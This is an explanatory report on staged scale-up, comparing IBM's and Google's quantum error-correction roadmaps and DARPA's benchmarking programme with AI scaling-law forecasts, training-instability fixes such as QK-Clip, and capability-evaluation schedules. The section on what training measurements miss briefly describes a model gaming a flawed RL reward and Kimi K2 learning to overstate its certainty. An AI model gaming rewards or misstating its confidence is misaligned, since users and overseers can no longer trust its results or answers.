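| Starling | 2029 | Whether everything works together with 200 logical qubits | Not due; IBM has tested the cooling system |

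Loon appeared on schedule. IBM's *The future of computing is quantum-centric* (2026) reports that Loon's qubits connect to as many as six others, compared with four in Nighthawk. IBM's Oliver Dial explains in Live Science's *IBM unveils two new quantum processors* that Loon, a 112-qubit device, was the first test of all the new features together. For the chip to work as a fault-tolerant memory, he says, all of the 112-plus copies of these features must work extremely well, and "yield may be low at first". If each copy had a 99% chance of working, all 112 would work on about a third of chips, and at 99.9%, on nearly 90%. Loon can therefore be a useful test even if it makes a poor memory. The evidence for its delivery comes from IBM and concerns the connections, which are easier to demonstrate than a protected logical qubit.

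Kookaburra is meant to join a quantum memory to a logical processing unit, which operates on encoded information. Together they make up one module of Starling. In March 2026 IBM still wrote that Kookaburra "will demonstrate" this. The company's release of 11 November covers Nighthawk in detail but does not mention Kookaburra, so it gives no evidence that Kookaburra had been delivered, though seven weeks of the year remained.

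For Cockatoo, IBM plans to connect two Kookaburra modules with l-couplers, which carry quantum information between chips. Its engineers tested the couplers in 2026 without waiting for Kookaburra. They joined Nighthawk processors with four l-couplers and transferred quantum states with 99.3% fidelity. The target is 99.9%, so the links still introduce about seven times the target error. This is good staging, because IBM found the shortfall on a processor it already had, a year before Cockatoo is due.

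IBM has also begun to test the cooling that Starling will need. IBM (2026) reports that its engineers joined two refrigerator modules and cooled them together to less than 15 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. They planned to install Nighthawk processors in the modules later in the year. IBM's roadmap also includes a test of magic state distillation in 2028, a year before Starling. This process purifies the special quantum states that some logical operations use up.

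A count of logical qubits can mislead, just as a count of physical qubits can. In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had encoded 70 logical qubits, about a third of Starling's planned 200, and used them to finish a calculation in about 15 minutes that leading classical methods could not complete in a feasible time. But according to IBM's November release, the July experiments first ran on Heron, a processor older than Loon, so they did not test Loon's connections or Kookaburra's logic. Logical qubits also differ in how well the code protects them. Starling's target of 100 million operations is therefore harder to meet and more informative than its target of 200 logical qubits.

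### The same name for a different milestone

IBM's earlier roadmap measured progress in physical qubits, and the company did well, reaching 1,121 with its Condor processor in 2023. It then planned to join several chips into larger systems, including a 4,158-qubit system built from Kookaburra chips and due in 2025. That year IBM instead unveiled Loon, which has a tenth as many qubits as Condor.

IBM had changed its error-correcting code, and therefore what it counted as progress. It now argues that scaling up earlier codes would take an unfeasible number of physical qubits. The new code needs fewer qubits but connections that are harder to make, so IBM could learn more from 112 well-connected qubits than from another thousand linked only to their neighbours.

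IBM kept the name Kookaburra through this change but gave the processor a different milestone. The old milestone was mainly about joining chips, which is now the goal for Cockatoo. The new one is about operating on encoded information. Anyone who checks only whether IBM has delivered a Kookaburra could wrongly conclude that it met the old milestone a year or so late.

Nighthawk's target for 2027 has changed less visibly. ZeroUno's *Verso il quantum fault-tolerant* reports a goal of up to nine linked modules of 120 qubits each, or 1,080 qubits, running 10,000 operations. In November 2026 IBM announced that it would instead link two new processors of 520 qubits each, or 1,040 in total. The qubit count is almost the same, but the number of junctions between chips falls from at least eight to one. Much of the risk has moved from joining chips to making a bigger chip, which will contain 2,034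 physical qubits in all. IBM eventually wants to link hundreds of chips, and a two-chip machine will provide less evidence than a nine-chip one about whether performance holds up as the number of chips grows.

According to ZeroUno, IBM warns that it may change or withdraw its current goals. It has good reason to keep that option open, since staged scale-up works only if engineers can revise the plan in response to results. But outsiders can judge the revised plan only if they know which test each processor was supposed to pass and whether it did.

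### Google's route to one error in a million

Google defines its milestones mainly by error rates. The first was a 2019 calculation that Google claimed no classical computer could match. The second was a demonstration, published in 2023, that a larger surface code could outperform a smaller one. The third is a long-lived logical qubit with an error rate of about one in a million, made from about a thousand physical qubits. Later milestones add logical operations and more qubits, up to a machine with about a million physical qubits.

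The distance-7 code of 2024 lies between the second and third milestones. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* gives its logical error rate as 0.143% per correction cycle, and its lifetime as 291 microseconds, 2.4 times that of the best physical qubit on the chip. If the error rate keeps falling by a factor of 2.14 for each increase of two in the code distance *d*, the rate per cycle will be

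0.00143 / 2.14^((*d* − 7)/2)

| Code distance | Physical qubits (2*d*² − 1) | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97 | 1 in 700 cycles (measured) |
| 15 | 449 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 25 | 1,249 | 1 in 660,000 |
| 27 | 1,457 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 39 | 3,041 | 1 in 135 million |
| 51 | 5,201 | 1 in 13 billion |

The logical error rate first falls below one in a million at distance 27, which takes 1,457 physical qubits. The paper gives the same figures. With qubits of this quality, the 4,158-qubit system on IBM's old roadmap would have had room for two such logical qubits.

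The factor of 2.14 applies ten times between distances 7 and 27, so any error in it compounds, as an error in a fusion exponent does over a large step. The statistical uncertainty of 0.02 changes the result by only about 10%. The choice of decoder matters more. With another decoder, the team measured an error rate of 0.171% and a factor of 2.04 on the same processor. At those values, a distance-27 code would make 1.4 errors per million cycles, so Google would need distance 29 and 1,681 qubits.

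Google obtained both pairs of figures by decoding the data after the experiment. A working computer has to decode as it runs, and one correction cycle takes 1.1 microseconds. Google showed that a decoder could keep up at distance 5 for up to a million cycles, on a separate 72-qubit processor. This faster decoder was less accurate, with an error-suppression factor of 2.0 instead of 2.18. A distance-5 code produces 24 measurements per cycle and a distance-27 code produces 728, so the decoder would have to process about 30 times as much data in the same time.

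Better components would help more than extra qubits. According to the paper, halving the physical error rate would reduce the logical error rate of a distance-27 code by four orders of magnitude. Ideally, the logical error rate scales as the physical error rate raised to the power (*d* + 1)/2, which is 14 at distance 27, and 2¹⁴ is about 16,000. But when the team deliberately added errors to its codes, the exponent was only about 80% of the ideal. If that shortfall persists at distance 27, the improvement would still be about 2,400-fold, but the forecast depends heavily on errors occurring independently.

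### Looking for rare errors with a simpler code

The extrapolation leaves out the hourly error bursts that Google found with its repetition code, because the distance-7 code fails far too often to reveal them. By the formula above, a surface code would need about 5,200 qubits to reach one error in ten billion cycles, the rate at which the bursts showed up.

The distance-29 repetition code needed only 57 qubits. It can't protect a real quantum computation, but researchers can use it to diagnose errors they would otherwise first see on a much larger machine.

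Google had already used this approach on its previous processor, where high-energy impacts limited how low the error rate could go. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports that the error rate fell faster with code distance after the team removed the data recorded around one impact. This result pointed to the impacts as the cause before the engineers altered the junctions.

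The hourly bursts that set the limit in 2024 looked different from those impacts. Each affected about 30 neighbouring qubits and decayed with a time constant of about 400 microseconds, whereas the earlier disturbances had lasted tens of milliseconds. The team also found a milder type of failure, in which one or two detectors suddenly recorded over three times as many errors for tens or hundreds of cycles. It recorded no failures at distance 29, but attributes this to luck in decoding the worst bursts.

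The bursts hardly matter for a target of one error in a million. At distance 51, the extrapolation predicts about 0.8 errors in ten billion cycles. An error floor of one in ten billion would more than double that rate, and adding more qubits would then achieve little.

This estimate assumes that bursts affect a surface code as they affect a repetition code, but they may harm a surface code more. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) models events, such as cosmic rays, that temporarily raise the error rate across a whole code. These events increase a repetition code's failure rate, but the code keeps its threshold. The toric code, a close relative of the surface code, loses its threshold if the error rate during these events exceeds the normal threshold, so engineers could no longer make the logical error rate as low as they liked by adding qubits.

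The model does not fully match Google's bursts, which covered about 30 qubits instead of a whole code. A distance-27 surface code would have far more qubits than that. The comparison is still a warning that a repetition code can detect a rare error without showing how much damage the error would do in the code engineers intend to use.

The 2025 experiments by Kurilovich and colleagues only partly explained the hourly failures. Other kinds of hardware are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the research company HRL reported that errors on its silicon processor fell about fivefold as the company enlarged a repetition code. This is encouraging for silicon, but a surface code on the same qubits would be a much harder test.

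### Error budgets

Before building a larger processor, engineers use an error budget to find out which parts of the present one cause its logical errors. They measure each component's error rate separately, simulate the whole code with those rates, and calculate how much each source contributes to the total. Then they compare the predicted total with the measured logical error rate.

Google's budget divides up 1/Λ, where Λ is the factor by which the error rate falls when the distance increases by two. Because 1/Λ is roughly the physical error rate divided by the threshold rate, the contributions approximately add. The budget for the 72-qubit processor includes:

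- errors in operations on one or two qubits
- errors in measuring and resetting qubits
- errors in data qubits that wait while others are measured
- leakage
- stray interactions between qubits during two-qubit operations

Two-qubit operations contributed the most error, so improving them is the obvious priority. Leakage and stray interactions, which can cause errors in several qubits at once, made up about 17% of the total. The team expects these correlated errors to become more important as the others shrink. If engineers halved every other contribution but not these, the correlated share would rise to about 29%.

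The simulation predicted a Λ 20% higher than the team measured. The known error sources therefore account for about five sixths of the measured 1/Λ, and the remaining sixth has no identified cause. An engineer who extrapolated over ten steps from the component measurements alone would underestimate the error rate by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about six. Google avoids this mistake by extrapolating from the measured Λ, which already includes the effect of the unknown errors. But nobody can tell whether an unidentified source will stay the same size on a larger chip.

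The remainder in the budget is a useful warning that something is missing, even before anyone knows what. The team suspects that extra correlations caused the weaker response in the test with added errors, and these correlations could also explain part of the remainder.

The share of checks that detected an error also rose with size, from 7.7% at distance 3 to 8.5% at distance 5 and 8.7% at distance 7. The team attributes this to unwanted couplings between qubits and to edge effects, which matter less in a larger code. It expects both to level off, and the next larger processor will test that prediction. If detections keep rising, Λ will probably fall as the code grows, and 1,457 qubits won't be enough.

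Engineers can also use an error budget to set the target for the next processor. In the 2022 simulations, reducing all the component errors by 10% was enough to make larger codes better than smaller ones. Engineers could then work on individual components and check their progress without building a bigger code each time. This kind of budget cannot account for hourly bursts of errors because it uses error rates measured in ordinary operation.

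### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

Most of the evidence for a roadmap comes from the company that published it. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) in 2024 to check such plans independently and determine whether any company can build, by 2033, a utility-scale quantum computer, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost.

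| Stage | What the company has to provide | Maximum award | Active companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A concept for a utility-scale machine, with a plausible path to building it | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | A research plan, its risks, and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
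| C | Hardware and designs for evaluators to test, to show that the machine can be built and will work as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

Stage A lasts about six months. DARPA selected the first group of 18 companies in April 2025, according to Network World's *Federal quantum bet grows with DARPA's $125 million PsiQuantum award*. Eleven entered the year-long Stage B that November. Smith (2025) reports in *DARPA Advances 11 Companies to Next Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Phase* that they had to refine their plans, identify the major engineering risks and propose prototypes. This is the same exercise as assigning unknowns to processors, except that outside experts examine the list.

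On 7 October 2026 DARPA announced that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ had moved on to Stage C, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. Microsoft and PsiQuantum were already in Stage C, having entered through an earlier DARPA programme. PsiQuantum plans to skip the intermediate machines that most of its competitors are building.

The early stages include some evidence from hardware. IonQ says it gave DARPA data from prototypes during both. In Stage C, the evaluators inspect and test hardware themselves. PsiQuantum describes site visits, live demonstrations and hands-on component tests, and says dozens of experts attended its reviews in 2025. Both companies have an interest in presenting the process as rigorous, but their accounts agree on what it involves.

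Jacobs writes in *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* that the evaluators number in the hundreds and come from universities, industry and government laboratories. Six months into the programme, its manager at the time, Joe Altepeter, said they had found "huge obstacles" for every design but nothing that ruled out success. DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

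One of the laboratories on the test team belongs to the University of Maryland. The university's *UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract* (2026) explains that the contract funding the laboratory's testing also pays it to work with a leading quantum company on new applications. These two roles need to be carefully separated if the tests are to be independent. DARPA's conflict-of-interest policy bars contractors from giving it technical support while also working as technical performers.

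DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) defines each stage by what a company must produce, and sets no common error rate or number of qubits. This makes sense for machines as different as trapped ions and superconducting chips. But DARPA treats the companies' submissions as commercially sensitive, so the public learns which companies have advanced but can't see the evidence.

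A company's stage is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its hardware. Google is in Stage A despite its below-threshold memory, while several companies in Stage B or C have published nothing comparable. DARPA also lists only companies with active contracts, so a company can drop off the list between stages without having failed.

DARPA can withhold further QBI funding from a company that fails to advance, but the company can still build its next processor with other money. Because DARPA checks plans while development continues, its evaluators have more influence the earlier they report their findings. IonQ's Stage C agreement runs through 2029 and covers several generations of its machines, so a problem found in one could still lead to changes in the next. IBM expects to deliver Starling in 2029, only two years after Cockatoo. If the evaluators find a fault in the links between Cockatoo's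 modules, IBM will have little time to correct it without delaying Starling.

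## Small AI training runs as tests for large ones

Testing a larger quantum code usually requires a bigger chip, but an AI developer can train a small version of a planned model on hardware the company already has, using fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less text. A very large run costs too much to repeat with different settings, so developers choose the settings in small runs. They also use the small runs to forecast how the large one will go, then check its progress against the forecast.

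### Fitting a curve to small runs

In pretraining, engineers judge a model by its loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. The basic scaling law relates the final loss to the computation *C* used in training:

loss = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *c*

The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks as *C* grows, and *b* determines how quickly. Engineers train a series of models with the same method but increasing computation, then find the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best match the final losses. They then put the planned run's computation into the formula to forecast its loss.

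Suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and end with losses of 2.00, 1.79 and 1.63. These results fit *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, so each tenfold increase in computation removes 21% of the loss above 1. For a run of a million units, 10,000 times the largest of the three, the formula gives 1.25. A straight line through the points on logarithmic axes, which ignores *c*, would give 1.08. Even with the right formula, an error of 0.01 in the third loss would change the forecast by about 0.08. Developers therefore need more than three runs and must tune each one well, because one badly chosen setting can distort the whole curve.

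### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known early example of using small runs to predict a large one. Engineers fitted a scaling law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, they forecast its final loss on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, without using any partial results from the run. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

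They also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. A small model may solve a hard problem only once in hundreds of attempts, so they averaged the logarithm of the success rate. On this scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in ten to succeeding every time. The method fails if a model never solves a problem. They therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was accurate. OpenAI reports that the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

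OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of performance that remained hard to predict. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. It first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, which can mislead it into judging by the outcome. It then has to judge a bet whose outcome did not match its odds. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task, so extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, may occur when a wrong answer fits the patterns of ordinary text better than the right one, because larger models follow those patterns more confidently.

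A 10,000-fold extrapolation is far larger than those in fusion, where ITER's radius is about twice JET's. It worked because the loss followed the same curve over the whole range, whereas tokamak confinement behaved differently under strong heating. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the amount of computation, so outsiders cannot check the fit. The loss forecast was also made after the run had started, so it could show whether training was on course but could not inform the decision to begin.

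### Why a smooth loss can hide uneven task scores

Users care about what a model can do, and its skill at a task may not improve smoothly as the loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho summarise a long dispute about this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, where models below a certain size do little better than chance at a task and show no trend, but performance jumps in larger models. Small runs would not help predict such a jump. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps can disappear when the tasks are scored differently.

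The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic came partly from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a ten-step task earns credit only if every step is right. If models of increasing size get each step right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, and errors are independent, they complete the task 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time. Scoring individual steps gives better early warning of such jumps, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done.

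Better scoring does not remove every jump, so scoring does not explain all emergence. Lourie and colleagues cite work in which some improvements stayed "stubbornly emergent", and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that careful choice of metrics reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. Small models can still sometimes give warning of a jump, since GPT-4's programming forecast used success rates too low to show up in an ordinary test score.

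*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the particular difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that a model gives to the wrong answers. As a model improves, the right answer usually becomes more probable, but a particular wrong answer can too. The score depends on which answer is more probable, so a forecaster has to predict both probabilities.

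Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to find out how common irregular scaling is. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula based on the loss. Scores on the other 28 fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or jumped.

The same task can also show different trends in two experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that offered a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while a study with a wider range showed one. Fusion physicists had the same difficulty when they estimated exponents from a single tokamak.

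Even the text used to measure the loss matters. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one training collection looked better than another when researchers measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. This may explain part of the disagreement about task forecasts. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, research from 2025 found that models trained on the same data have about equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size and design. A developer who changes the data between the small runs and the large one can no longer rely on equal loss to indicate equal abilities.

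The 39% comes from one set of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make task forecasts more reliable. For now, a developer has to check that performance on a particular task follows a curve before extrapolating it, and a smooth loss curve is not enough evidence of that.

### Provoking large-model failures in small models

A large run can also fail outright with settings that worked in a smaller model. One cause is in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. The model calculates a score, called an attention logit, for each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If one score is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to a single token. Training may then diverge, meaning that the loss rises instead of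 falling. Researchers ran into this problem with a 22-billion-parameter vision model.

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Two models that differed about a thousandfold in size both diverged. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a small model with a high learning rate can stand in for a larger one with an ordinary rate. Fusion physicists similarly use a stronger magnetic field to make a small plasma resemble a large one, but they know which ratios they have to match, whereas Wortsman and colleagues relied on an observed pattern.

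The remedy also worked at both sizes. It rescales the queries and keys, the two sets of values from which the model calculates its attention logits. With this change, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, the highest the team tried.

The team then recorded the largest attention logit early in training for models of several sizes. Every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. By fitting a curve to the measurements, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would have a largest logit above 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. In a separate test, they forced large logits on a tiny model. Its loss rose at about 1,000, and by 10,000 it predicted text worse than a model with no attention.

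Wortsman and colleagues also looked for problems that nobody had documented well. They tracked the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Gradients shrank as models grew, until they were about as small as 10⁻⁸, the constant that the standard training algorithm, AdamW, uses to avoid dividing by zero. At that point the algorithm changes the parameters too little, and part of the model may stop learning. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Engineers who watched only the loss could easily have mistaken this fault for the model's normal limit.

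The team studied failures that build up slowly but did not try to reproduce the sudden spikes in loss that also interrupt large runs. Their largest models were far smaller than those that companies train today.

### Kimi K2's intermediate run

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI met the same problem while preparing a much larger model. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes that model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for any one token. The engineers wanted to train it with Muon, an algorithm that lets a model learn more from the same amount of text than AdamW does. To test Muon at scale, they first trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Its largest attention logits soon passed 1,000, a level at which the engineers usually see loss spikes and sometimes divergence.

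The rescaling that Wortsman and colleagues used does not work in K2, because K2's memory-saving form of attention never computes the keys in full when the model is in use. Another existing remedy caps the logits directly but lets the underlying values keep growing.

The engineers therefore added a step called QK-Clip to the training algorithm. K2's attention works through many parallel units called heads. After each update, the software compares each head's largest logit, *S*, with a threshold, *τ*. If *S* is higher, it shrinks the parameters that produce the head's queries and keys so that their product is multiplied by *τ*/*S*. If the threshold is 100 and the logit is 400, it can halve both sets of parameters, which brings the logit back to 100. The step leaves heads below the threshold unchanged.

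| Run | Total parameters | Active parameters | Clipping threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 30 | Clipping hardly changed the loss |
| Intermediate | 53 billion | 9 billion | none | Logits passed 1,000 |
| Full | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 100 | No loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens |

The small run tested for side effects, with a threshold deliberately stricter than K2's. The full model had about 20 times as many total parameters as the intermediate model, but only 3.6 times as many active ones.

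The logit growth seen in the intermediate run recurred in the full run, where the logits quickly rose to the cap of 100. Clipping contained the growth, with about 13% of the heads needing it at least once in the first 70,000 steps and none after that. Moonshot never trained a full-sized K2 without clipping, so nobody knows whether that run would have failed. This is still a good example of staged scale-up, because the engineers found the fault in a model large enough for it to appear and changed the algorithm before starting the expensive run.

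Later work shows that the logit figures do not carry over to other models. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which works normally, and they did not grow during further training. *DriveZero* (2026) used QK-Clip with a threshold of 1,000 in a self-driving model and avoided the loss spikes that occurred without it. Engineers probably learn more from how fast the logits are growing than from their size. Clipping also failed in *Musec* (2026), where a small language model trained at a very high learning rate diverged with both plain Muon and Moonshot's version but stayed stable with a method that limits the updates themselves.

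### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers have less experience with forecasts for RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, one GPU-hour being an hour's work by one AI chip. They trained models to solve mathematics problems, rewarded correct answers, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. That share cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

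*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the success rate after *C* GPU-hours, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. The model makes half its eventual gain by *C*ₘ GPU-hours, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. From the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, the team predicted a success-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law of the kind used in pretraining, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, also matched the team's forecast, which extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

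These forecasts were easier than they look. With the fitted values for the longest run, *C*ₘ = 10,909 and *B* = 1.70, the formula gives 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested only whether the curve stayed nearly flat. The extrapolation also covered only a twofold increase in computation, compared with a 10,000-fold increase for GPT-4's loss.

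The curves may be more useful for choosing between training methods. The team raised the batch size (the number of answers used for each update) from 768 to 2,048. This raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but moved the halfway point from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the formula gives 79% of the eventual gain with the smaller batch and 21% with the larger one, so a team that picked the leader at that point would choose the method with the lower ceiling. Fitting both curves can prevent this mistake if the runs are long enough to show where each will level off. Repeated runs gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.015, so a smaller difference is weak evidence that one method is better.

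Some RL methods broke down before they reached their ceilings. Often the warning sign was a high truncation rate, the share of answers cut off because they were too long. When the rate reached 10 to 15%, performance typically fell and did not recover on its own. With the team's final recipe, the rate stayed below 5% for most of the smaller model's training and below 2% in Scout.

In this respect the larger model was safer, but it fared worse with another training method, called GSPO, which sometimes caused sudden drops in performance. The researchers could rescue the 8-billion-parameter model by restarting from an earlier saved version. They tried this repeatedly with Scout, but the instability came back each time, and they found no software bug that explained it. A team that had tested only the small model would have started a large run with a recovery plan that did not work.

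*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which the success rate rises by a fixed amount each time computation doubles. Both fitted the existing measurements very well. In mathematics, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computation covered by those measurements. They were less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Most runs end long before the curve levels off, so the simpler rule is often good enough. However, it has no upper limit, so it cannot show when further training will stop being worthwhile.

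A reliable range of about a factor of two is small compared with the steps companies take. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI's RL computation grew more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. A developer staying within the tested range would need three intermediate stages to cover a tenfold increase.

### What engineers watch during a run

During a run, engineers can monitor the loss, the gradients and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes, such as attention logits. They also save complete copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and give the model held-out tests, which use questions kept out of training.

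| Diagnostic | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Divergence, sudden spikes, results worse than forecast | The cause, and faults that are still building up |
| Gradient size | Updates that are becoming too small or too large | Faults that leave the gradients looking normal |
| Activations | Growth towards instability before the loss reacts | The exact danger level, which differs between models |
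| Truncation rate in RL | Answers growing too long, a frequent sign of instability | Instability with other causes |
| Saved checkpoints | When a fault began, and a place to restart | A cause that remains after the restart |
| Held-out tests | Memorised answers, or progress that has stalled | Abilities and behaviour outside the tests |

The choice of held-out test matters. In Khatri and colleagues' smaller-batch runs, scores on unused problems from the training collection kept improving, while scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early. The team would have missed this plateau if it had tested only on the unused problems.

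Some popular diagnostics are uninformative. One is entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, which researchers have proposed as a predictor of RL performance. Khatri and colleagues found almost identical entropy curves in two runs with different batch sizes, although one model did much better than the other on separate benchmarks.

### Behaviour that these measurements miss

Most of these diagnostics measure how efficiently a model learns and whether its training is stable, so a run can meet every forecast and still produce a model that behaves badly. The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so behaviour that appears in one answer out of 100,000 hardly affects it. In RL, a model can raise its measured success rate by exploiting a flawed reward, so the curve can climb smoothly even when the model isn't solving the problems.

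Kimi K2's pretraining run was stable, but Kimi Team acknowledges that the model may overstate its certainty because of the reinforcement learning that followed. In that stage, the model graded its own answers against written rules, some of which discouraged disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong". The smooth loss curve and the attention logits could not reveal this overconfidence. To detect it, developers would have to ask questions that the model cannot answer reliably, compare its stated confidence with its accuracy, and repeat the test on each larger model.

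## Capability evaluations and pauses during AI scale-up

Developers have to decide how often to test a growing model's behaviour. Testing takes time, but a dangerous ability can appear between tests. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both tied the schedule to effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests at every fourfold rise, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework at every twofold rise. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the framework to 18 December 2023.

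Both companies relied on capability evaluations, in which testers try to draw out a model's full abilities to see whether it can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI planned to first fine-tune a copy of each model for dangerous tasks, because testing an ordinary copy might underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. It would then test the model with and without its safeguards.

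Tests control scaling only if a bad result has consequences. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a process in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' written policies share.

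### Fourfold and twofold steps

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a *k*-fold rise takes 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months. Suppose that each year developers use five times as much computation and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a fourfold rise takes about six months.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time between tests, fourfold interval | Time between tests, twofold interval |
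|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 15-fold | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 50-fold | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |

Tests scheduled this way become more frequent when growth speeds up, but within a single training run they are closer together near the start. Suppose a new model uses 16 times the computation of the last one and trains at a steady rate for 100 days. It passes the old model's total after about six days. With a twofold interval, engineers test it on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. With a fourfold interval, they test it only on days 25 and 100, so three quarters of the run's computation takes place between those two tests.

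Critics of the fourfold interval pointed to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues had found that this ability emerged over about a fivefold increase in computation. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold step covers 86% of that range. If one test fell just before the ability began to appear, the ability would be almost fully developed by the next. A twofold step covers 43%, so at least two tests would fall within the range. The critics added that another ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less, which could fall entirely between two tests at fourfold intervals.

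In-context learning is harmless in itself and appears early in training, so it is weak evidence of how fast a dangerous ability would emerge in a large model. But it shows that a model can change significantly within a fivefold increase.

A company can build in a safety margin to allow for the ability a model gains between tests. If it tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, it can set the alarm at the ability it would expect from a model with less than a quarter of the effective compute of a dangerous one. A model that just misses the alarm at one test should then not become dangerous before the next. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives another reason for a margin: users will get more out of a model after its release than testers could demonstrate beforehand.

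A margin works if the ability grows gradually enough for a weaker model to show signs of it. If the ability goes from absent to complete within one step, the margin gives no warning. Shorter intervals help more in that case, but they require twice as many tests. A twofold interval also matches the range over which forecasts of RL performance in mathematics have been reliable.

### From computation to capability levels

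OpenAI has since organised its framework around what a model can do. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. The company tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

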